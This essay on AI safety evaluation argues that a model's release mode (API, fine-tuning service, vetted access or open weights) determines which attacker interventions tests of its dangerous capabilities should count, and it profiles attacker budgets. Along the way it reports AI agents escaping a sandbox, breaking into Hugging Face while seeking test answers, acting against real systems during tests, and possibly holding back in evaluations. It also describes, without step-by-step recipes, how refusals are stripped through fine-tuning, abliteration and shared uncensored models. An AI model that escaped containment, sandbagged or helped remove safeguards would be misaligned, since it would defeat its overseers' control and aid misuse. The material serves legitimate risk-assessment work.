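# How a model's release mode determines which tests of its dangerous capabilities are realistic

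## What capability elicitation measures, and how models are released

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's computers. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. The results influence whether the developer releases the model, to whom, and with what protections.

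Testers start from a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm, by what route, and at which steps an AI model would help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require more safeguards or withhold release. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its users and banning accounts. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before outsiders get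 the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

*Path to Astra* (2026) places OpenAI's model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach it. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework may soon change, since the company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

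### Two tests, in biology and in cybersecurity

A common test of a model's biological capabilities is a set of written questions. OpenAI's set, written by experts in the field, covers five stages of making a biological weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and includes questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In such tests, according to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, testers put hundreds of questions to the model and a program scores the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score but give a less complete picture. By December 2025, models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that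 tests advanced models. A high score shows that the model has knowledge a weapon-maker would want, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

Cybersecurity tests can come closer to the real act. A cyber range, as AISI uses the term, is a simulated network of computers and services that experts build for a model to attack. AISI reported on its hardest range, a well-defended company network named Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model began on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login for it. AISI gave it only the objective of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2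 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

### Why a first answer understates ability

If a tester asks a finished model one dangerous question and gets nothing useful back, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, but there are other possible explanations.

A model that fails a test may simply have refused. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a tester learns something about the safeguard from a refusal but almost nothing about the underlying ability. Testers therefore prefer to use a helpful-only model, which almost never refuses, with the filters switched off. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reading the model's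 written reasoning can help testers distinguish a refusal, or an artificially weak answer, from a real limit.

A model may also fail a test because the prompt was too bare to draw out a full answer, or because the model lacked tools. A model that can only write text can't check whether its attack code works, but one with a command line can run the code, read the error message and try again.

Testing a model with too few attempts can also miss a capability. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI range that involves a 32-step break-in to a corporate network, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If that rate is accurate and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, a tester who ran the range once would have an 80% chance of recording a failure. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts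 is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*, or about 89% for ten attempts, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can try that many times.

The length of each attempt, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), also matters. When AISI ran its ranges on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, performance was still improving at the limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve it further. Testers also need enough time with the model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In a week, testers can seldom build new software around a model or repeat the runs that went wrong.

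Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A tester who skips elicitation may therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do.

### Interventions, from shallow to deep

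An intervention is anything a tester or attacker does to a model or its inputs to raise the model's performance. Interventions range from changing only the inputs to changing the model itself.

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A tester might ask the model to plan before it answers, or to split a task into smaller ones.

Scaffolds and tools change the software around the model. A scaffold is a program that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and passes the result of each step back to it. Some scaffolds run several copies of a model that criticise one another's work. Tools can include a command line, a programming environment or the internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute gave agents internet access to match what an attacker would have, and how in a few runs the agents used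 it to act against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and now tightly restricts internet access. The restriction is sensible, but it may leave agents in some tests with fewer tools than a real attacker would have.

In repeated sampling, the tester generates many answers and keeps the best. This works well when good answers are easy to recognise. A tester can run a piece of attack code to see whether it opens the system, but a proposed change to a laboratory protocol is harder to judge without an expert or an experiment. A hundred candidate answers therefore help a novice in biology less than a novice in hacking.

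Fine-tuning is further training on new examples or rewards. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that were set during the original training and determine how the model responds. It can remove the model's tendency to refuse requests or teach it new skills.

Activation editing changes a model's activations, the signals that pass through it while it runs, without changing its weights. A tester might find the activation pattern that goes with refusing and subtract it. Tampering includes changes to weights and activations, but not to inputs.

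Every technique that AISI lists in its protocol belongs to the first three kinds, which require only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access. They call it grey-box access when testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data or see some of its internal signals, and white-box access when testers have full control of the internals. They cite work in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous abilities that testers had entirely missed when using only inputs and outputs.

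### Release modes

A release mode is the way outsiders get a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats release modes as a spectrum from a company's internal use to the free download of everything, with one sharp boundary where the public gets the weights.

At the closed end, only the developer's staff use the model. This setting can still be demanding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage, and *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document by IT之家, explains that staff can connect a model at this stage to the internet, the company's chat system and its code. The developer also keeps every control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed kinds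 of failure that its earlier tests had missed.

Most of the public uses advanced models through an API, an interface through which users send inputs and receive outputs while the developer keeps the weights. A chat website gives much the same access. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor use, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, update the model or its filters, and withdraw the model. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Anthropic model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

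Some providers also offer fine-tuning. The customer sends training data, and the provider trains a model on it and hosts the result without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. The provider can still monitor use, filter content, ban customers, and update or withdraw the model, and it can also inspect the training data. But the customer now uses a model that differs from the one the developer tested. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

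Under vetted access, the developer picks its users and relaxes the safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a clear example, in which Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Vetted access is a little hard to place on a single spectrum of release modes, because fewer people can use the model but those who can are able to get more out of it. The developer can still monitor users and cut them off, but it relies less on filters and more on having chosen the right users.

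An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies and has no accounts to ban. Users can remove any filter that ships with the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the correction works only where downstream users choose to adopt it. A developer can open a closed model later, but cannot withdraw an open one because copies remain in other hands.

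### Why every result is a lower bound

A tester who tries three interventions and keeps the best score knows the model can do at least that well on the task. Trying a fourth could raise that score but not lower it. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and says it will reassess its tests as techniques improve.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The researchers train models to hide an ability until someone supplies a password. Because they know the ability is there, they can check which methods find it. Even the Zero Energy result is a lower bound on capability. AISI thinks that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve on it.

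A model that does a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the elicitation method was too weak, and the score alone does not show which. Faced with this uncertainty, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

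The lower bound applies to the task as the testers built it, and a real attack may be harder. The Zero Energy range had no human defenders, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A success on that range therefore doesn't set a lower bound on what the models could do to a company with an alert security team.

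If a stronger method may always find more, "test as hard as possible" has no natural stopping point. It can also produce results that are less relevant to the release decision. AISI cautions that its Zero Energy results do not reflect performance with the safeguards used in public deployment, and Anthropic has to judge the same weights twice, once for release to everybody and once for release to vetted organisations. If a tester can bring out a dangerous ability only by retraining the weights, the finding looks alarming for a model that anyone can download, but it is less clear what it proves about a model that the public can only query. This raises the question of which interventions should count when judging a particular release.

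## Working out which interventions are realistic from the access people will have

The argument for choosing interventions by the access people will have rests on three premises:

1. An evaluation of misuse risk estimates the most dangerous performance that an attacker could get out of the model.
2. An attacker can use only the interventions that their access permits and their resources cover.
3. The release mode determines the attacker's access.

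The interventions a tester should count therefore depend on the release mode. The realistic intervention set contains those the assumed attacker could carry out with the access and resources they would have.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for a human attacker and need to do at least as well as that attacker would. In generalization-bounding elicitation, they ask how dangerously the model itself might act in real use, which tests can understate if, for example, the model holds back. The argument from access applies only to human attackers. A model can hold back in tests whatever access the public has, so a closed release is no reason for testers to skip fine-tuning if they are worried about the model holding back.

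CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example of how access limits what people can get from a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate. Safeguards on models including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable blocked the reverse engineering it needed, treating it as an attempted attack, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models. Its purpose was legitimate, but an attacker blocked in the same way could also have switched.

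The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the release mode determines access, because people can get more access than the developer announced.

### The argument as a formula

Let *a* be the attacker's access and *B* their budget, which covers money, skill and time. (How large a budget to assume is a separate question.) Let *I*(*a*) be the set of interventions that access *a* permits, *c*(*i*, *a*) the cost of intervention *i* to someone with that access, and *s*(*i*) the model's score on the dangerous task after that intervention. The elicited capability is then:

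E(*a*, *B*) = max { *s*(*i*) : *i* ∈ *I*(*a*) and *c*(*i*, *a*) ≤ *B* }

The evaluator reports the highest score from any intervention that the access permits and the attacker has the resources to carry out. Attackers can combine methods, so an "intervention" here means the whole combination, such as fine-tuning a model, running it in a scaffold and giving it a hundred attempts at each task. Using the model exactly as served also counts as an intervention.

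Testers need to take the highest score across all the realistic interventions, including those that change only the input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested versions of Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used five attacks that change only the input and six that tamper with the weights or activations. The ordinary version answered 70% of the questions correctly with no attack, 75% under the best input attack and 71% under the best tampering attack. A tester who used only tampering attacks, assuming they were the strongest, would have reported 71% instead of 75%. Tampering probably had little to recover because developers had not tried to remove this version's biology knowledge.

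Now compare two kinds of access, *a* and a wider one, *a*′. Suppose the wider access permits everything the narrower one does, so that *I*(*a*) ⊆ *I*(*a*′), and that no intervention costs more under it. Let *i*\* be the best intervention that the attacker can afford under *a*. The attacker can still carry out and afford *i*\* under *a*′, so the maximum there is at least *s*(*i*\*). Therefore:

E(*a*′, *B*) ≥ E(*a*, *B*)

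Wider access or a larger budget can raise the elicited capability or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. The size of any increase depends on the model and the task. In a guide to testing AI agents, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, expected that testers with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service could do significantly better than it had.

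The inequality also lets a developer save work by testing first under the widest access it thinks plausible. If the model's true maximum score under that access is below the capability threshold, it is also below the threshold under every narrower kind of access, so the developer doesn't need to work out a separate set of interventions for each. If the score is above the threshold, the testers have to find out which kinds of access make such a score possible.

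In practice, testers try only some of the interventions in the set, so their best score is a lower bound on E. METR (2024) addresses this in its elicitation guidelines by asking testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough to cover what further elicitation might find.

### One model under three kinds of release

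In an invented example, a model is tested for a dangerous ability on a scale from 0 to 100, with a capability threshold of 60. The model scores 10 as served and 40 with the best prompting and scaffold that testers can devise. Testers get it to 50 through a fine-tuning service that screens customers' training data, and to 63 with unrestricted fine-tuning of the weights. The attacker in this example has the resources for all of these methods.

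| Release mode | Most effective realistic intervention | Score | Against the threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Best prompting and scaffold | 40 | Below |
| API with a fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning on data that passes the screening | 50 | Below |
| Published weights | Unrestricted fine-tuning | 63 | Above |

The model passes for two release modes and fails for the third, although the weights, the test and the threshold are the same. If a developer judged an API release by the score of 63, it would restrict the model because of an ability that its customers cannot reach. If it judged a release of the weights by the score of 40, it would publish a model that crosses its threshold, and could not take the weights back. The score of 10 is a poor guide to any of the three releases, since even an API customer can get a score four times as high.

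The API release's pass is more secure than the fine-tuning service's. The API release has a margin of 20 points for prompts and scaffolds that the testers failed to think of. The fine-tuning service has a margin of 10, and part of that depends on the screening. If customers can get harmful training data past the screening, the score will rise from 50 towards 63. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) reports basic limits to defences that screen samples one at a time, so a careful developer would not treat the 50 as fixed.

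The gap can be at least this wide in real models. Che and colleagues also tested versions of Llama that they had put through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. One version scored 24% on the biology questions, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised its score to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%, slightly above the 70% the model scored before unlearning. A tester limited to inputs would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

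This mismatch has occurred in practice. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of how it tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 before releasing their weights. OpenAI, by contrast, fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to see whether an attacker could raise its capabilities to the company's "High" threshold, and METR (2025) reviewed the method.

Developers can also account for release mode by moving the threshold instead of the score. Tse and colleagues propose that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of as-released capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can oversee how they use it. That makes sense for a developer that has tested only the unmodified model. But they also want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, and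 a developer that does both needs to be clear about why it lowers the threshold. Lowering it because people can fine-tune the model would count fine-tuning twice, since the measured score already includes it. The lower threshold can still account for the fact that nobody can monitor users or ban them, which the score leaves out.

### When published weights give people less

The inequality between wider and narrower access depends on the wider access including everything the narrower one offers and making nothing more expensive. Published weights can fail both conditions, even though they look like the widest possible access.

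The software around a hosted model does not come with its weights. That software may include web search, a browser, a place to run code and a system for keeping track of long tasks. METR's 2024 guidelines supplied some basic agents, meaning models set up with scaffolds and tools, but METR expected developers to have significantly better ones, with improvements such as more advanced browsing, better use of images and more computation spent on choosing each action. "Use the developer's own agent" therefore belongs to *I*(API) but not to *I*(weights), so the sets are no longer nested.

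How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who wants answers to questions about laboratory procedures needs few tools, while someone planning a long break-in needs many. Outsiders can also build or borrow substitutes, and the gap shrinks as these improve. A tester preparing for a release of weights should therefore run the fine-tuned model in the best scaffold that outsiders could plausibly get. It is safer to use the developer's own scaffold unless there is good reason to think outsiders couldn't match it.

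Hardware costs can make some interventions unaffordable. An API customer pays a small fee per request because the provider owns the machines. Someone who downloads a very large model has to find machines that can run it, and may need more to fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues conclude that for the largest open-weight models, the risk of modification is concentrated among well-resourced actors. In the formula, publication enlarges *I*(*a*) but also raises *c*(*i*, *a*) for some of the interventions in it, so the set that a small budget can cover may shrink. Suppose the invented model is so large that a small group can't afford to run or fine-tune it. If the developer publishes the weights but offers no API, that group gets nothing from the model, whereas it could have reached 40 through an API.

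A tester shouldn't rely too heavily on this, because attackers don't have to own the hardware or alter every weight. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering, describes such attacks as increasingly accessible because of cheap methods. These include LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and abliteration, which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests.

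Companies also rent out services for modifying open models. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune and run open models without handling the weights themselves. The company can see what its customers do and turn them away, so an attacker who rents has somewhat less freedom than one who owns the machines. But the relevant cost is still the cost of the cheapest route that would work for the attacker, which may be far less than the price of the machines.

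### Access that changes after the test

Over a model's lifetime, people may get access that the developer did not announce, or had not yet decided to give at the time of testing.

Thieves can take a model's weights, and METR's guidelines list theft, along with publication and changes made by the developer's own staff, among the reasons to assume that someone will modify the model. A developer can make theft less likely by letting fewer people and AI agents handle the weights directly, and Redwood Research suggests that services like Tinker could help by letting researchers do much of their work without direct access. These measures may not be enough, since even a leading developer's isolation can fail. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI models, during a test in July 2026, exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment and then broke into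 Hugging Face, though they were looking for test answers and not for weights.

Theft and leaks have different consequences. A thief may keep the weights private, so that only one actor gains full access. An actor able to rob a leading developer probably also has a large budget, so the tester has to change both *a* and *B*. A leak makes the weights available to everyone, as publication does, but without the preparation a developer might have made before publishing.

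A developer can also choose to publish the weights later. Tse and colleagues describe the staged release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations and other preparations were complete. If the developer of the invented model followed the same path, the relevant score would rise from 40 to 63 on the day the weights came out, without any change to the model. Adding a fine-tuning service to an existing API would raise the score less, from 40 to 50.

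Occasionally a service gives people more access than its provider intended. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move one model's reasoning to another, which could make it cheaper to train a rival model.

Tests for a later change in access can wait only if the developer controls that change. A developer decides when to publish weights or open a fine-tuning service, so it can test again before doing either. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts before any change in release mode. A theft comes without notice, so if one is plausible, testers have to measure before the first release what a thief could do with the model.

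Even if access stays the same, more interventions become known as researchers publish new methods. For hosted models, Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests periodically. While the model stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can notice that it has become more dangerous and respond. Once the weights are public, a later test can still reveal a problem, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Testers therefore need to forecast future methods, or leave a margin for them, before the weights are released.

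When access is uncertain, developers should consider each possible case separately instead of averaging the scores. Suppose the developer of the invented model plans an API release and puts the chance of theft at 5%. There is then a 95% chance that attackers can reach a score of 40 and a 5% chance that one of them can reach 63, which is over the threshold. The average, 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 63, is about 41, which would make the release look safe even though no attacker would face a model with that score. The developer should decide whether a 5% chance of the worse case is acceptable.

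### Whether a closed model needs fine-tuning tests

In an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, one commenter proposed a rule for when testers should fine-tune a model. They can skip fine-tuning if they want to know how safe the model is to deploy as it stands behind a closed API. If the API offers fine-tuning, they should fine-tune the model with the API's protections in place. If they want to know what bad actors could do with stolen or published weights, they have to fine-tune, because bad actors would train the model on the task they wanted it to do. The commenter also rejected the idea of publishing first and relying on the community to report problems, as software projects do, because attackers have no reason to install a corrected model.

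The rule follows from the formula, and METR's guidelines contain nearly the same one, except that in METR's version fine-tuning stops being a concern only if there are strong guarantees against theft. The forum rule treats deployment behind an API and theft as separate questions, which is correct as a point about what a test measures. But every closed model has weights on somebody's servers, so every developer of a closed model faces both questions. Putting a model behind an API therefore justifies skipping the fine-tuning tests only if the developer also has good security.

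How good the security must be depends on what a thief could do with the weights. If unrestricted fine-tuning raised the invented model's score only to 45, a thief could not get it over the threshold on this test, and moderate security might be enough. If fine-tuning raised the score to 63, security would matter a great deal. The developer can't tell which is true without fine-tuning the model, or at least a close relative of it. So a developer that skips the test because its security is strong hasn't measured how strong that security needs to be. This seems a good reason to run fine-tuning tests on any closed model that might be near a threshold, even if the result has no bearing on what API customers can do.

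The rule also doesn't cover attackers who use two models together. Someone with only API access to a strong closed model can collect its answers to harmless-looking questions and train an open-weight model on them. To measure this risk, testers would have to do the same and then score the open model. Fine-tuning the closed model would not measure it, because the attack never changes that model's weights.

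Testers may also fine-tune a closed model for reasons other than imitating an attacker. METR asks testers to do at least basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions and uses its tools properly, and Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on custom data gives a more reliable upper bound on capability. In these cases, fine-tuning helps testers learn about abilities that attackers, who can't fine-tune the model, might still reach in another way.

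The forum's further suggestion, that developers report two results separately, is more useful than the rule itself. A "mitigated" score would cover what people can do while the developer's protections are in force, including any screening of fine-tuning data. An "unmitigated" score would cover what they could do with stolen or published weights, using fine-tuning, activation editing and unlimited attempts to get around refusals. The developer could try to make the model resistant to fine-tuning before the unmitigated test, but could not restrict how testers tried to overcome that resistance. For an API release of the invented model, the two scores would be 40 and 63. If the developer published only the 40, outsiders could not see how much higher the score would be if someone stole the weights.

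## Deciding how much money, skill and time to assume

An attacker's access to a model determines what they could do with it, and their money, skill and time determine which of those things they are likely to do. A tester has to choose a value for the budget *B* before they can calculate a score with the formula E(*a*, *B*).

The budget a test assumes for an attacker can change the result a good deal. TechInformed reports on a government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts. The testers gave K3 initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, paying for ten attempts instead of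 one raises an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 10% to 65%. According to Zhang, Moonshot charged $3 per million output tokens for an earlier model, K2.5, in April 2026. At that price, one attempt would cost up to $300 and ten up to $3,000.

Besides money, the tester has to decide how much computing power, machine-learning skill, subject knowledge, training data, organisation and time to assume the attacker has.

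### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes that testers describe an attacker by six attributes, each divided into tiers.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Prompts models through existing interfaces; runs their own copy; builds tools and workflows around models; changes weights; makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | Knows nothing relevant; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can carry it out and troubleshoot alone; has complete mastery |
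| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One to four people sharing all the work; about 4 to 12 with an informal leader; 12 to 30 with defined roles; 30 to 100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Public resources; restricted resources, such as a university laboratory; purpose-built facilities of their own; large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000; $1,000 to $50,000; $50,000 to $1 million; $1 million to $10 million; over $10 million |
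| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months |

The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. The terrorism figures measure how long people planned, while the hacking figures measure how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed. Zhang uses both only as rough proxies.

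Compute has no row of its own. It falls partly under infrastructure, which covers what the attacker already has, and partly under finance, which covers what they could buy or rent. Training data has no row either, and a tester who plans to fine-tune the model should add one. An attacker who only wants to stop a model from refusing requests needs little data, and Tse and colleagues point out that the model itself can generate the harmful examples. Teaching a model a new skill probably takes better data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

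### A completed profile

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, and has pursued the plan for several months with little money. Zhang codes this person as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. Each code limits the test:

- **P3 (knowledge):** The participants should be PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, since undergraduates would get stuck on steps this attacker finds easy. If a model is working alone, testers can supply those steps as hints.
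- **C1 and I2 (organisation and infrastructure):** Each participant works alone, with the equipment a university laboratory would have.
- **F1 (money):** Everything the attacker buys, including tokens and rented computers, has to cost less than $1,000.
- **T4 (time):** One to six months allows for many sessions and for learning the tools, so a single afternoon would be too short.
- **S2 (technical skill):** The attacker can run a downloaded model but cannot retrain one.

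Zhang concludes that this attacker would gain more from help with planning than from facts, so tests of planning should come before knowledge questions. The other example, a group of five criminals with more money and AI skill but less knowledge of their targets, calls for roughly the opposite order. Describing both attackers as "moderately capable" would hide this difference.

Tiers can be hard to assign. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chat interfaces, which fits S1 better than S2. The difference matters much more for published weights than for an API release, because someone at S2 can download an altered copy of the model and run it. Similarly, the criminal group gets the code I3, which Zhang defines as infrastructure that attackers own and control, even though the group rents its infrastructure. Testers should therefore write a one-sentence justification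 beside each code.

They should also do this before they see any results. The invented model scores 40 with the best prompting and 63 with unrestricted fine-tuning, against a threshold of 60. A developer that wants to publish the weights and has seen both scores can decide that no realistic attacker would manage the fine-tuning, and report 40. It may do so in good faith, since there is usually some argument for assuming a weaker attacker. Zhang compares a profile to the pre-analysis plans that researchers in medicine and economics file before a trial, and suggests a public registry to record each profile before the results are known.

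A written profile also makes tests easier to compare. If one laboratory assumes a novice and another a trained biologist, their results may differ even when the models are the same. A developer can still assume too weak an attacker in a profile written in advance, but outsiders can then see the assumption and object to it.

### Four types of actor, and why the differences shrink

Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, use a simpler scheme for published weights. It has four types of actor:

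- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone. They run the model with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and other ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** have one machine's worth of computing power and use public tools for LoRA, other fine-tuning and model editing.
- **Professional teams** can fine-tune all of the weights, edit the model, build agents around it and optimise the whole system.
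- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a developer's own team.

The two schemes differ on how rare some skills are. Zhang puts anyone who changes weights at S4, the second-highest tier, while Tse and colleagues expect a skilled developer with one machine to do it. Recent evidence favours Tse and colleagues, at least for removing refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a tool, released in late 2025, that does this with a single command. After its release, people published about 338 new "uncensored" models a month on Hugging Face, up from about 89.

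More importantly, an ordinary user doesn't need the skills of a professional team if the team shares its work. Tse and colleagues note that a team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. The first person to carry out an intervention needs all the money, skill and time it takes, but everyone after them needs only enough to download and run the altered model. A tester who rules out fine-tuning because the assumed attacker lacks the skill may therefore underestimate what that attacker can use.

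People already share uncensored models on a large scale. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary hardware, or about 2.4 per original. Only 24% of the people who produce altered models also redistribute them. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Deleting an original therefore achieves little. 10a Labs reports that copies remained in circulation even after the account behind 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face.

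These counts are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories and did not measure its accuracy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a different method, reports 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models raise that average (the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million), and one person can download a model many times. Still, both counts suggest that non-experts can get a model without refusals.

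There is much stronger evidence that people share models with refusals removed than models with added skills. People who remove refusals often want to share the result, whereas a group that had trained a model to help with a biological weapon might keep it secret. Someone who downloads a team's altered model benefits from the team's machine-learning skill and training budget, but doesn't gain a laboratory, practical experience or more time. After a developer releases a model's weights, testers should therefore raise the attacker's effective technical skill and leave the other attributes unchanged.

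### What the largest models cost to run and change

Large models are harder to spread in this way. Of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model as of July 2026 (Dugan, *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, 2026). Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Featherless, a company that hosts open models.

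Holding those files in memory would take at least 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Zhang prices each chip at roughly $40,000, so the chips alone would cost about $800,000, near the top of tier F3. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving K3 in production. At the same price, 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million, which falls in tier F4. An attacker with no customers to serve could use fewer chips, particularly with a compressed version of the model, though compression may also reduce what the model can do.

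Renting changes these figures greatly. Thinking Machines has opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to everyone without a waitlist and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*). Beam (2026) lists Tinker's training prices from 17 July 2026 as $0.74 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b, $3.72 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and $4.84 for Kimi K2.6. At those prices, training on 100 million tokens would cost about $74, $372 and $484, all within Zhang's lowest money tier.

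Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that in an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an expert used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even models built to resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

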